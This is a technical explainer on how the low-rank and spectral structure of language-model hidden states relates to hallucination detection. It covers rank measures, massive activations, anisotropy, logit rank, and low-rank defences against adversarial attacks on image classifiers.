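# Low-rank structure of hidden states and hallucination detection in language models

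## Hidden states, matrix rank and hallucination

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A model may say that Google was founded in 2001 instead of 1998, in a sentence as fluent as the correct one. Researchers call this kind of error a hallucination. As the model writes, it computes a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer, and anyone who runs the model can record these vectors. Most of their variation lies along a few of the thousands of available directions. The question is whether this structure can reveal hallucinations.

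Several groups have built hallucination detectors that count, using different formulas, how many directions a set of hidden states occupies, and treat a high count as a warning. This count measures how variation spreads over directions, so it can separate true answers from false ones only if their hidden states differ in that spread. The hidden states may instead differ in some other way, such as where they lie in the space.

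### Three matrices made of hidden states

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Part of each layer, the attention mechanism, moves information from token to token. The hidden state of the last token can therefore carry information about the whole text before it, which makes it a natural place to look for signs of error.

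A hidden state has hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) examines models of about 7 billion parameters, whose hidden states have around 4,000 entries. The individual entries have no privileged meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with every weight matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A sound description of the geometry should not depend on such a rotation, which is one reason to use singular values, since rotation does not change them.

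A single hidden state is one point, so it has no spread. Researchers collect several hidden states into a matrix in three ways, which they do not always distinguish.

A **token matrix** holds the hidden states of all tokens in one text at one layer, as columns. A text of 200 tokens gives a matrix of roughly 4,000 rows and 200 columns. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) computes its hallucination score from a token matrix, which takes one pass through the model to produce.

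A **sample matrix** holds one vector for each of several answers to the same question. In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question ten times, choosing randomly among likely tokens, and kept the middle-layer hidden state of each answer's last token. These ten vectors form the columns of the matrix, and their spread reflects how much the answers differ.

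A **dataset matrix** holds one vector for each of many different examples. Lee and colleagues used the vector of each example's last token, with 4,135 examples from the question set TruthfulQA and 20,000 from a dialogue set. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), a study of which layers of a model give the most useful representations, instead averaged the vectors of all tokens in each text. It also measured token matrices, and used the name "prompt entropy" for the measurement on token matrices and "dataset entropy" for the one on dataset matrices.

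Low rank in one of these matrices does not, by itself, imply anything about the other two. Suppose all tokens within a text had the same hidden state, but this vector pointed in a new direction for each text. Every token matrix would then have rank one, while the dataset matrix would have the highest rank its size allows. Conversely, if tokens scattered widely within each text around an average that was the same for all texts, the token matrices would have high rank and the dataset matrix low rank.

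Real models follow this pattern less neatly. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) traces the low rank of token matrices in the middle layers to the beginning-of-sequence token, whose hidden state grows to an extreme norm there. A sample matrix made of last tokens does not contain that token, so compression within a text is not evidence that the hidden states of ten answers to a question will point in the same direction.

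### Singular values and centring

Every matrix has a list of non-negative singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on. If the columns are points in space, σ₁ measures how far they collectively extend from the origin along the direction in which they extend most. The next value, σ₂, measures the same thing but considers only directions perpendicular to the first. The full list is the matrix's spectrum, and the number of values above zero is its rank.

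The exact rank of a matrix of measured data is almost useless. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, point out that a tiny perturbation can change it. They also give an example of a matrix in which each singular value is half the previous one. This matrix has full rank at any size, even though the first two or three singular values account for nearly all of the sum of squared singular values.

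Many studies work with covariance eigenvalues instead of singular values. To obtain them one subtracts the average hidden state h̄ from each of the N hidden states hᵢ, a step known as centring, and forms

C = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ,

which is the definition that *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies to hidden activations. The eigenvalues λᵢ of C are the variances along its perpendicular directions. They equal σᵢ²/N, where the σᵢ are the singular values of the centred matrix. Squaring makes the large values dominate further, and this has consequences below.

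Centring can change the result more than the choice of formula does. Without it, the distance of the whole cloud from the origin counts as spread along one direction, and this distance is large for hidden states. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* that hidden states tend to crowd into a narrow cone, so the vectors of unrelated texts still point in similar directions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how alike the outputs of language models are, reports that uncentred embeddings give lower dimension counts because the mean direction dominates their spectrum.

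Not all studies subtract the mean. Wang et al. and Raimondi et al. decompose the raw matrix, and Skean et al. use the word "covariance" for a product computed without centering. Two studies can therefore use "the effective rank of the hidden states" for quite different quantities.

The size of the matrix also limits its rank. Ten answers give a matrix of rank at most ten, or nine after centring; *Intention Collapse* (2026) gives the general limit as N − 1 for N centred examples. An effective rank of 8 is therefore close to the maximum for a matrix of ten answers, but would mean severe compression in a dataset matrix of several thousand examples. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that small samples also make the participation ratio, one of the measures defined below, highly biased, and proposes a corrected estimator.

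A token matrix has one column for each token in the text. Skean and colleagues found in the small model Pythia-410M that longer texts raise the raw spectral entropy and that repeated tokens lower it in the middle layers. Neither length nor repetition makes a text true or false, so a detector that uses a token matrix has to control for both.

### Five ways to count directions

Del Giudice (2020) interprets the dimension measures as the number of perpendicular directions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the actual set, whose variances are unequal. This number need not be whole. The formulas differ in how much weight they give to directions with little variance.

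**Effective rank** comes from signal processing. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, turned the singular values into shares of their total and took the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The effective rank is 1 when only one singular value is non-zero, and it equals the ordinary rank when all non-zero singular values are the same. Multiplying the matrix by a constant does not change it. The paper's example is a 4 × 4 matrix whose columns become more alike as a correlation ρ rises. Its ordinary rank stays at 4 for any ρ below 1, while its effective rank falls from 4 at ρ = 0 to about 1.5 at ρ = 0.9.

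Some studies use covariance eigenvalues instead of singular values in the same formula. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) does so, citing Roy and Vetterli. This is valid because a covariance matrix's eigenvalues are also its singular values, but the result is the effective rank of the covariance matrix, which can differ greatly from that of the hidden-state matrix.

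**Stable rank** compares the total squared extension with that of the strongest direction:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

The stable rank never exceeds the ordinary rank, and small perturbations barely change it, but a single large column can lower it sharply. Ipsen and Saibaba show that deleting a column can raise the stable rank, which cannot happen with ordinary rank. For example, a matrix of a hundred perpendicular columns of length 1 has a stable rank of 100. Adding one more perpendicular column of length 100 lowers the stable rank to 1.01, although the first hundred columns are unchanged. The effective rank of the enlarged matrix is 20. A huge hidden state at the first token of a text has much the same effect on the stable rank of the text's hidden-state matrix.

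The **participation ratio** uses the eigenvalues:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

Like the effective rank, the participation ratio ranges from 1 to the full dimension. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* explains that the two can differ because the effective rank is based on entropy, which responds more to a long tail of small eigenvalues than a ratio of squares does.

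**Relative numerical rank** is the number of singular values within a chosen factor τ of the largest, that is, those with σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ. The D-Score of Raimondi and colleagues is this count for a token matrix. The count is easy to interpret, but it depends on the choice of τ and jumps when a singular value crosses the threshold.

The **log-determinant** adds up the logarithms of the eigenvalues:

log-determinant = Σ ln(λᵢ + α).

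It measures the volume that the points fill rather than the number of directions they span. The small constant α prevents a zero eigenvalue from sending the sum to minus infinity, and zero eigenvalues are certain with ten answers in a space of 4,000 dimensions. EigenScore, an early detector based on sampled answers, uses this quantity, and Wang and colleagues set α to 0.001 when they ran it as a baseline.

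Unlike the four dimension measures, the log-determinant depends on scale. If all hidden states become ten times longer, it rises by about 4.6 for every direction in use. Such growth is common. *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026), which traces how seven language models represent lengths of time, reports that activations grow in size by one to two orders of magnitude from the early layers to the late ones. Log-determinants from layer 5 and layer 30 are therefore not comparable without some correction for scale.

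### A worked example

If a matrix has singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, they add up to 13, so their shares of the sum are 0.769 and three times 0.077. The entropy of these shares is 0.794, and its exponential, the effective rank, is about 2.2. The squares of the singular values add up to 103, and dividing by the largest square, 100, gives a stable rank of 1.03. The relative numerical rank counts the values within a chosen factor of the largest. It is 1 for a factor of 5, because the three smaller values are too small to count, and 4 for a factor of 10.

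The table compares this matrix with an even matrix and with one that has two strong directions and no weak ones. The eigenvalues are the squared singular values, without the factor 1/N.

| Measure | 10, 1, 1, 1 | 10, 5, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, from singular values | 2.21 | 1.89 | 4 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 1.18 | 1.65 | 4 |
| Stable rank | 1.03 | 1.25 | 4 |
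| Participation ratio | 1.06 | 1.47 | 4 |
| Count within a factor of 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Count within a factor of 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Log-determinant, α = 0.001 | 4.61 | −5.99 | 12.88 |

Every dimension measure gives 4 for the even matrix, so the choice of formula doesn't matter there. For the two uneven matrices, the measures differ in both value and order. Effective rank in its original form is higher for the first, while its eigenvalue version, the stable rank and the participation ratio are higher for the second. The simple count can be higher for either, depending on the tolerance. Real hidden states also have uneven spectra, so the choice of formula can change their order too.

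Centring can reverse the result again. If the value 10 comes entirely from a mean that all four columns share, subtracting the mean removes it and leaves 1, 1, 1. For the same four hidden states, the effective rank then rises from 2.2 to 3 and the stable rank from 1.03 to 3.

### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it referred to output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage the input document does not support, even a true one. With general-purpose chat models, the emphasis moved to facts about the world, and Wang and colleagues use the word this way, for output that is fluent and plausible but factually incorrect.

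Factual accuracy and faithfulness to the supplied text are separate standards, and an answer can meet one but fail the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the text supplied to a model gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, but the model answers 1998, which is the correct year. A benchmark that checks answers against world knowledge will mark this correct, while one that checks them against the supplied text will mark it as a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) argues that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures, so it tests its methods under both kinds of definition. Raimondi and colleagues combine the two, counting a text as hallucinated if it contains at least one false or unsupported claim.

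Any detector that looks only at hidden states can also miss false claims that leave no internal trace because the model has stored nothing that contradicts them. Raimondi and colleagues therefore try to detect only unsupported claims that the model's internal state marks as doubtful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can hallucinate with little uncertainty when its knowledge is systematically wrong or out of date.

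Hallucination labels often come from a rule. Wang and colleagues compared each answer with a reference answer using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words they share, and labelled any answer scoring under 0.5 a hallucination. This rule can mislabel a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference.

### How researchers test a detector

A detector gives each answer a score, and the usual measure of its quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. If two hallucinated answers score 2.4 and 1.5 and two correct ones score 1.9 and 1.2, the hallucinated answer scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector has an AUROC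 of 1.

Only the order of the scores counts, so the reversals in the table matter. If the matrix with values 10, 1, 1, 1 came from a hallucinated answer and the one with 10, 5, 0, 0 from a correct answer, the original effective rank would order the pair correctly and the eigenvalue version would reverse them. The choice of matrix matters at least as much. Wang and colleagues obtained AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.86 from the effective rank of sample matrices, but only about 0.57 when they applied the same formula to neighbouring layers of a single response.

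Spectral scores are computed from singular values or eigenvalues, without training on labels. The main alternative is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states with labelled examples. The most common kind, logistic regression, learns one weight for each entry of the hidden state and converts the weighted sum into a probability. Unlike a spectral score, a probe can use any difference in position between correct and hallucinated examples, but it needs labels and may fail on data unlike its training data.

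Suppose the hidden states from correct and hallucinated examples form two clouds of identical shape, one slightly offset from the other. After separate centring, the clouds have the same singular values, so every measure in the table gives the same result for both. A probe could still tell them apart by the difference between their averages, which Lee and colleagues call the mean shift. Counting directions is therefore poorly suited to detecting hallucination if it appears mainly as a mean shift, but if it appears as extra scatter, a spectral score might detect it without labels.

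The relevant experiments use two designs. In the paired-answer design, the model reads two supplied answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect, and researchers compare the hidden states. In free generation, the model writes its own answer, which a person or a rule then labels. Lee and colleagues chose paired answers to exclude differences that arise from generation, and they limit their conclusions to that setting.

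Free generation is closer to actual use, since the model makes the errors itself, but it also introduces more confounders that could mislead a detector. A model errs more often on hard or obscure questions, so a score that only detected unusual questions would appear to detect hallucinations. Paired answers hold the question fixed, but they test the model on errors in the supplied text that it might never have made. Sample matrices are hardly usable with paired answers, because their columns are answers the model wrote itself.

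## Why a language model's hidden states concentrate in few directions

A detector based on the spectrum of hidden states has to separate the effect of hallucination from the spectrum's usual shape, which is very uneven for any text, true or false. It is uneven because hidden states tend to share a common direction and a few tokens have hidden states with far larger norms than the rest. Subtracting the mean removes most of the shared direction but almost none of the effect of a token with a very large norm.

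### Anisotropy

A set of vectors is anisotropic if its vectors point in some directions more than others. The usual test is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Vectors scattered evenly through a space of 4,000 dimensions would have an average cosine similarity near 0, but a language model's hidden states have high cosine similarities even when they come from unrelated texts.

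*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* uses the word for a different quantity, the share of a matrix's energy that lies along its strongest direction:

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

The energy of a hidden-state matrix is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. The top singular direction's share of this energy is the reciprocal of the stable rank.

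When vectors have high cosines with one another, the strongest direction holds a large share of their total energy. If 200 vectors of length 1 all have a cosine of 0.6 with one another, that share is 60%. After centring, which subtracts the mean vector from each, the remaining energy is spread evenly over 199 directions.

The cause of anisotropy is unsettled. Bernas and colleagues list several candidates from earlier work, including the training objective, the gradients of rare words and the attention mechanism, and they note that some of the evidence relies on fragile metrics. They also tracked each token's input embedding through later training checkpoints and found that frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position than rare ones. The correlation between log-frequency and distance was about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, but −0.2 and 0.1 in two EuroBERT models, which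 train on a different objective. This is indirect evidence about hidden states, since an input embedding is only the starting point of the residual stream.

In theory, attention also makes tokens more alike, because each attention layer replaces a token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors it attends to, and repeated averaging removes differences. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, proved that in a network made only of attention layers, all tokens converge exponentially to one common vector. The proof requires only that at least one token be visible to all the others, directly or through intermediaries, as the first token is in a GPT-style model.

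Theorists call this process rank collapse, but it doesn't describe a complete transformer. Wu and colleagues also showed that adding normalisation, with suitable weights, allows stable states of any rank from one to full. Their networks lack the residual stream and feed-forward layers that real models have. The low rank that researchers measure in trained models has a more specific cause.

### Massive activations

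Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a handful of individual entries in hidden states are far larger than the rest. They call an entry a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the about 40,000 entries in the hidden-state matrix for a short sentence meet this definition.

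| Model | Largest entry | Median entry | Tokens with massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | The first token; the first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | The first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | The first token; punctuation; words such as "and" and "of" |

The four largest entries in LLaMA2-7B's hidden-state matrix are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. Given the other magnitudes that Sun and colleagues report, these four entries make up more than 95% of the matrix's energy.

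The positions of massive activations hardly vary. In LLaMA2-7B, they are always at entries 1415 and 2533 of the hidden state. They appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Across 100 long texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so its value depends little on the text's subject. Massive activations differ from the previously discovered "outlier features", which are entries that are fairly large at many tokens. LLaMA2-7B has ten outlier features, and none is at entry 1415 or 2533.

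Sun and colleagues tested whether the model uses these massive activations by changing them at the layer where they first appear and letting the computation continue. Setting them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five question sets from 69% to 37% and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 5.47 to infinity. Setting the same number of ordinary entries to zero did no harm. Neither did setting the massive activations to their average over many texts, which left accuracy at 69%. The model therefore depends on these activations but not on their variation from text to text. Sun and colleagues conclude that they work as constants, or bias terms, which the model stores at tokens that carry little meaning. The first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it.

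Researchers disagree about whether transformers must develop massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained models with explicit bias terms in the attention mechanism, and massive activations did not form. But Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, split the residual stream into a scratch channel and a protected channel from which the model reads its answer. If massive activations arose only because one stream has to serve both purposes, the protected channel should have stayed free of them. In a model with 290 million parameters, an outlier still formed there, concentrated on the first token. The largest dimension was 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in the standard model.

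However, the standard model in this experiment is an odd baseline because its outlier was no stronger at the first token than elsewhere. Vemula also reports that normalising the attention mechanism's queries and keys, a known technique, cut the ratio from 28 to 7 at about the same perplexity. A model can evidently predict text about equally well with much smaller outliers, so their size is a poor guide to the model's knowledge.

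### How one token forces a matrix towards rank one

A single token vector with a much larger norm than the others is enough to make a token matrix nearly rank one. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves this for the raw, uncentred matrix.

Let x₀ be the hidden state of the first token, and let x₁, x₂, … be the hidden states of the other tokens. Let M be the squared length of x₀ and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The total energy of the matrix of these hidden states is then M + R.

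The largest singular value has a useful property: σ₁² is the most energy that any single direction can capture. The energy along any direction one cares to choose is therefore a lower limit for σ₁². The proof chooses the direction of x₀. The first token lies entirely along it and contributes M. Every other token contributes its squared length times cos²θᵢ, where θᵢ is its angle to x₀. If α is the average of cos²θᵢ, weighted by squared length, these contributions add up to αR, so

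σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

Dividing by the total energy, and writing c for the ratio M/R, gives the share of the strongest direction:

σ₁² / (M + R) ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1).

With c = 9 and α = 0.1, the strongest direction holds at least 9.1/10, or 91%, of the energy. This share approaches 100% as the first token's hidden state grows (large c) or as the other tokens' hidden states align with it (α near 1). In practice, the growth of the first token's hidden state matters far more. In Pythia-410M, the lower bound is loose in the early layers and almost exact in the middle layers, where αR is small compared with M.

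The proof also limits the entropy of the energy shares. If the strongest direction holds a share p, entropy is greatest when the rest is spread evenly over the other r − 1 directions, which gives

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1).

For p = 0.91 and a text of 200 tokens, this is 1.12 bits, equivalent to 2.2 directions. The stable rank is at most 1.1.

Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, which does not square the singular values, is about 121 for the same matrix if the remaining 9% of the energy is spread evenly. Papers that use different measures can therefore report about two directions or more than a hundred for the same token matrix, and both be correct.

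Centring doesn't undo the collapse. With 200 tokens, the mean contains only 1/200 of x₀, so subtracting it removes about 0.5% of the energy that x₀ contributes. By contrast, centring completely removed the dominant direction of the 200 vectors with equal cosines.

The derivation assumes one oversized token, but Mixtral has several. A matrix with n oversized tokens approaches a rank of at most n, rather than rank one. The derivation also doesn't describe how the remaining tokens are arranged.

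### Compression across layers

In most models, this concentration appears at some layers and disappears at others. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* measured the entropy of token matrices across the layers of six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using about 7,500 school mathematics problems. Within the first few layers, the norm of the first token rose to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its earlier level, and the entropy dropped at the same layer. Layer-to-layer changes in the norm and the entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. Code, web prose and harder mathematics gave very similar curves, and single-prompt checks on models with 70 to 120 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

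At the same depth, most attention heads start directing much of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In roughly the last 15% of layers, the other tokens' norms grow to within a factor of ten of the first token's, and the entropy rises again. In Gemma 7B, the first token's norm also becomes much larger than the others', but this happens because all the norms start high and the early layers shrink every one except the first.

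To test whether the correlation across layers was causal, the researchers removed only what the first layer's feed-forward part adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. The first token's norm then stayed within twice that of the others, attention sinks disappeared, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The paper's text gives these values in bits, but its plots show normalised entropy. Half a bit corresponds to only 1.4 directions, which would still be severe compression, while a normalised entropy of 0.5 is halfway to the maximum on a logarithmic scale. Under either reading, the oversized first token accounts for the deep drop. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the activation builds up over several layers, and the researchers had to remove all of these contributions to eliminate compression.

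A hidden-state matrix of nearly rank one still holds much of the information in the text. Linear classifiers trained on hidden states from each layer did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where compression is strongest. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* takes this as a sign that compression helps such tasks. A simpler reading is that the entropy mostly measures the length of the first token's hidden-state vector, while the information is in the other tokens' vectors, whose arrangement barely affects the entropy.

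### Low rank in the outputs

Low rank also appears in a model's predictions, which is a separate claim from low rank in its hidden states. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026) builds a matrix using only a model's logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. Each row stands for a history, such as "The capital of France", and each column stands for a future, such as "is the city of", together with a candidate next token, such as "Paris". Each entry is the logit of that token when the model's input is the history followed by the future.

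The full matrix would be astronomically large, so they sampled about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures and kept 50 likely tokens for each future. The singular values followed a power law,

σᵢ ≈ C · i^(−s),

with s between 0.536 and 0.573 in five trained models. One of the five, Mamba-1.4b, is not a transformer, so the pattern doesn't depend on that architecture. An untrained copy of OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374, which suggests that the pattern comes from learning.

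The threshold is s = 1/2 because a matrix's energy is the sum of its squared singular values, which here scale as i^(−2s). This sum converges if s is above 1/2, so for any chosen accuracy, a fixed number of directions can approximate the matrix however large it grows. If s is below 1/2, the sum keeps growing with the matrix, and the number of directions needed grows in proportion to the matrix's size.

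The measured exponents are only slightly above the threshold. The relative error of the best approximation with r directions falls as r^(1/2 − s), so halving the error would take about 200 million times as many directions for OLMo-7b (s = 0.536) and about 13,000 times as many for Llama-1b (s = 0.573). Golowich and colleagues also mention that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows. "Approximately low rank" therefore describes how the spectrum behaves at very large sizes and doesn't mean that a few dozen directions suffice.

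The structure is still strong enough to use for generating text. If the rows of a matrix are linearly dependent, at least one row can be written as a weighted combination of others. For each of 50 prompts, the researchers found a weighted combination of histories made of scrambled, meaningless tokens that matched the prompt's logits on scrambled futures. They then generated 15 tokens by combining the model's logits after those histories. The continuations were recognisably related to the prompt. Their divergence from the model's own predictions, summed over the 15 tokens, was 4.95, compared with 6.55 for an earlier checkpoint of the same model and 17.56 for the model when it was given only the last five tokens.

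In a follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) proved that an efficient algorithm can reconstruct a model from its logits alone if the error of a rank-d approximation falls as a sufficiently large power of 1/d. In OLMo2-1b, they measured the error falling only as about d^(−0.1). At that rate, halving the error takes roughly 1,000 times the rank, so the theorem doesn't yet cover the models that motivated it.

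A language model computes its next-token logits by multiplying its final hidden state by a fixed matrix, so the rank of these logits cannot exceed the width of the hidden state. This limit would hold even if hidden states filled their space evenly.

Low rank in the next-token logits does not imply low rank over longer futures, as Golowich and colleagues show with an extreme case. In their example, the next-token logits are always a multiple of one fixed vector, so their rank is 1, but the multiple can be a different arbitrary number for every text. If each text is split into a history and a future, and these numbers are arranged in a table with histories as rows and futures as columns, the table can be any matrix, of any rank.

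Massive activations don't connect low-rank hidden states to low logit rank either. They concentrate the hidden states of one text's tokens in few directions at a middle layer, whereas the logit matrix compares the predictions that follow thousands of different texts. Low logit rank does imply that a much simpler system could produce the same predictions. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model has logit rank d exactly when it is equivalent to a system that keeps d numbers as its state and updates them by a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position. This result doesn't require the transformer's own hidden states to lie in d directions.

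### Small singular values can carry information

Evidence from the weights of language models suggests that when a few large values dominate a spectrum, the rest are not all noise. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the range of singular values expected in a large matrix of independent random numbers. Values outside this range are a sign of learning. Several matrices had values above the range, and some also had values below it.

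They then checked whether the directions associated with these values matter to the model's activations. In one BERT matrix, directions at both ends of the spectrum had overlaps above 0.5 with principal directions of the activations, compared with a little over 0.1 expected by chance. Directions inside the random range overlapped much less.

Staats and colleagues tested this more directly by sorting the singular values of Pythia's weight matrices into tenths and setting one tenth at a time to zero. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. In the two matrices of the feed-forward layers, however, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle. In BERT, removing the smallest tenth before training the model on a question-answering task made no clear difference to its final accuracy, but removing it after training sharply reduced accuracy.

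These are singular values of weights, and they don't carry over directly to hidden states. A small singular value of a weight matrix marks a direction that a layer shrinks, whereas a small singular value of a dataset matrix marks a direction along which examples vary little. But the general point applies to both, as a short calculation shows for hidden states. Suppose correct and hallucinated examples are equally common, and their means differ by 0.3 along a direction in which each group has a standard deviation of 0.1. A probe using this direction would reach an AUROC of 0.98. If the total variance of the hidden states is 100, the direction accounts for 0.03% of it, and removing the difference in means would not noticeably change any rank measure.

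### Variation that has nothing to do with truth

These studies cover mathematics problems, encyclopedia articles, code and scrambled tokens, and the main features of the spectrum are much the same throughout. None of the studies sorted its texts into true and false. A false sentence begins with the same first token as a true one, and the model gives that token nearly the same very large hidden state.

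Skean and colleagues found that the spectrum of a token matrix still varies from text to text, partly with length. Suppose the first token's hidden state has 100 times the norm of each of the others and is perpendicular to them. Doubling the length of an answer from 100 to 200 tokens then doubles the share of energy outside the first token's direction, from 1.0% to 2.0%, which is a problem for any score computed from a single answer. By comparison, raising the massive activation to one standard deviation above its average, as measured in LLaMA2-7B, changes the share for 200 tokens only from 2.0% to 1.8%.

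## Whether low-rank representations resist perturbation

If a network's hidden states occupy only a few directions, any perturbation in the other directions could in principle leave its output unchanged. This matters for hallucination detection because some detectors perturb a model and check whether its answer changes. Researchers first tested the idea on image classifiers, and the results depend heavily on whether the perturbation is random or chosen to cause errors.

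### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Suppose a layer projects every hidden state onto r of the d available directions. Random noise spread evenly over all d directions has the same expected energy in each, so the projection keeps r/d of that energy on average. With d = 4,096 and r = 64, it keeps 1.6% of the energy, and the noise shrinks to an eighth of its length. But a perturbation that lies within the 64 directions passes through unchanged. Low rank alone therefore protects against random noise, but protection against an adversary, who picks the most harmful perturbation of a given size, requires further conditions.

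Resistance to random noise is also common without low-rank structure. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so only movement perpendicular to that boundary can change its answer. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that, for inputs with d dimensions, the shortest perturbation that changes the answer within a random m-dimensional subspace is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. If m is 1% of d, the factor is 10. For a single random direction in 4,096 dimensions it is roughly 64, so a classifier can tolerate a lot of random noise even at points very close to its boundary.

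The r/d argument also depends on the network performing the projection. Hidden states can span only a few directions while later layers still respond to the others, and an adversary can exploit those responses. Suppose every input is either (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and a classifier decides by the sign of x₁ + 3x₂. It makes no errors, but its boundary is only 0.32 from each input because it responds strongly to a coordinate that never varies in the data. Projecting inputs onto the first axis increases that distance to 1. Here the projection helps against an adversary too, but it would make no difference if the classifier already ignored x₂.

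Most attacks on image classifiers limit the change to each pixel rather than the total length of the perturbation. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Langenberg, Balda et al., 2019) proves that projecting onto the data's subspace cannot make a linear classifier more vulnerable to such attacks, provided that the projection does not make its weight vector less sparse. This condition fails, for example, when the data lie along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the classifier reads only the first coordinate. The projection then changes the weight vector from (1, 0) to (0.64, 0.48). The vector's length falls from 1 to 0.8, which helps against perturbations of limited length, but the sum of its absolute entries rises from 1 to 1.12, so an attack with a fixed limit per coordinate becomes 12% more effective.

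### Low-rank defences for image classifiers

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and on the similar CIFAR-100. During training, they penalised the part of a layer's activations that a learned low-rank matrix could not reproduce. They added a second penalty to keep the activations from shrinking towards zero, because shrinking them would trivially reduce the first penalty. They did not train on adversarially perturbed images.

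They then attacked the classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an image in many small steps that each increase the classifier's error, while keeping the change to every pixel within a budget. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. They also tried transferred attacks, building the altered images against an ordinary network and then testing the low-rank one on them. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 steps, with the penalty on the last layer before the output.

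| Network and budget | Ordinary network | Low-rank network, direct attack | Low-rank network, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 8/255 | 31.0% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| ResNet-50, 20/255 | 4.5% | 76.6% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-18, 8/255 | 26.7% | 31.3% | 60.8% |
| ResNet-18, 20/255 | 2.3% | 15.7% | 23.6% |

The low-rank ResNet-50 is less robust than its remarkably high accuracy under direct attack suggests, because the transferred attack did more damage. An attack built for another network should do less damage than one built for the network itself, as it did with ResNet-18. The opposite result for ResNet-50 suggests gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop pointing towards harmful perturbations that still exist. Sanyal and colleagues tested transferred attacks because of this risk. Since both attacks stay within the same budget, the low-rank ResNet-50's accuracy against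 a capable adversary is at most 56.8% at 8/255 and 20.6% at 20/255. The ordinary ResNet-50's scores are probably too high as well, because increasing the attack from 7 to 20 steps cut its accuracy at 8/255 from 43.1% to 31.0%, and more steps might have cut it further.

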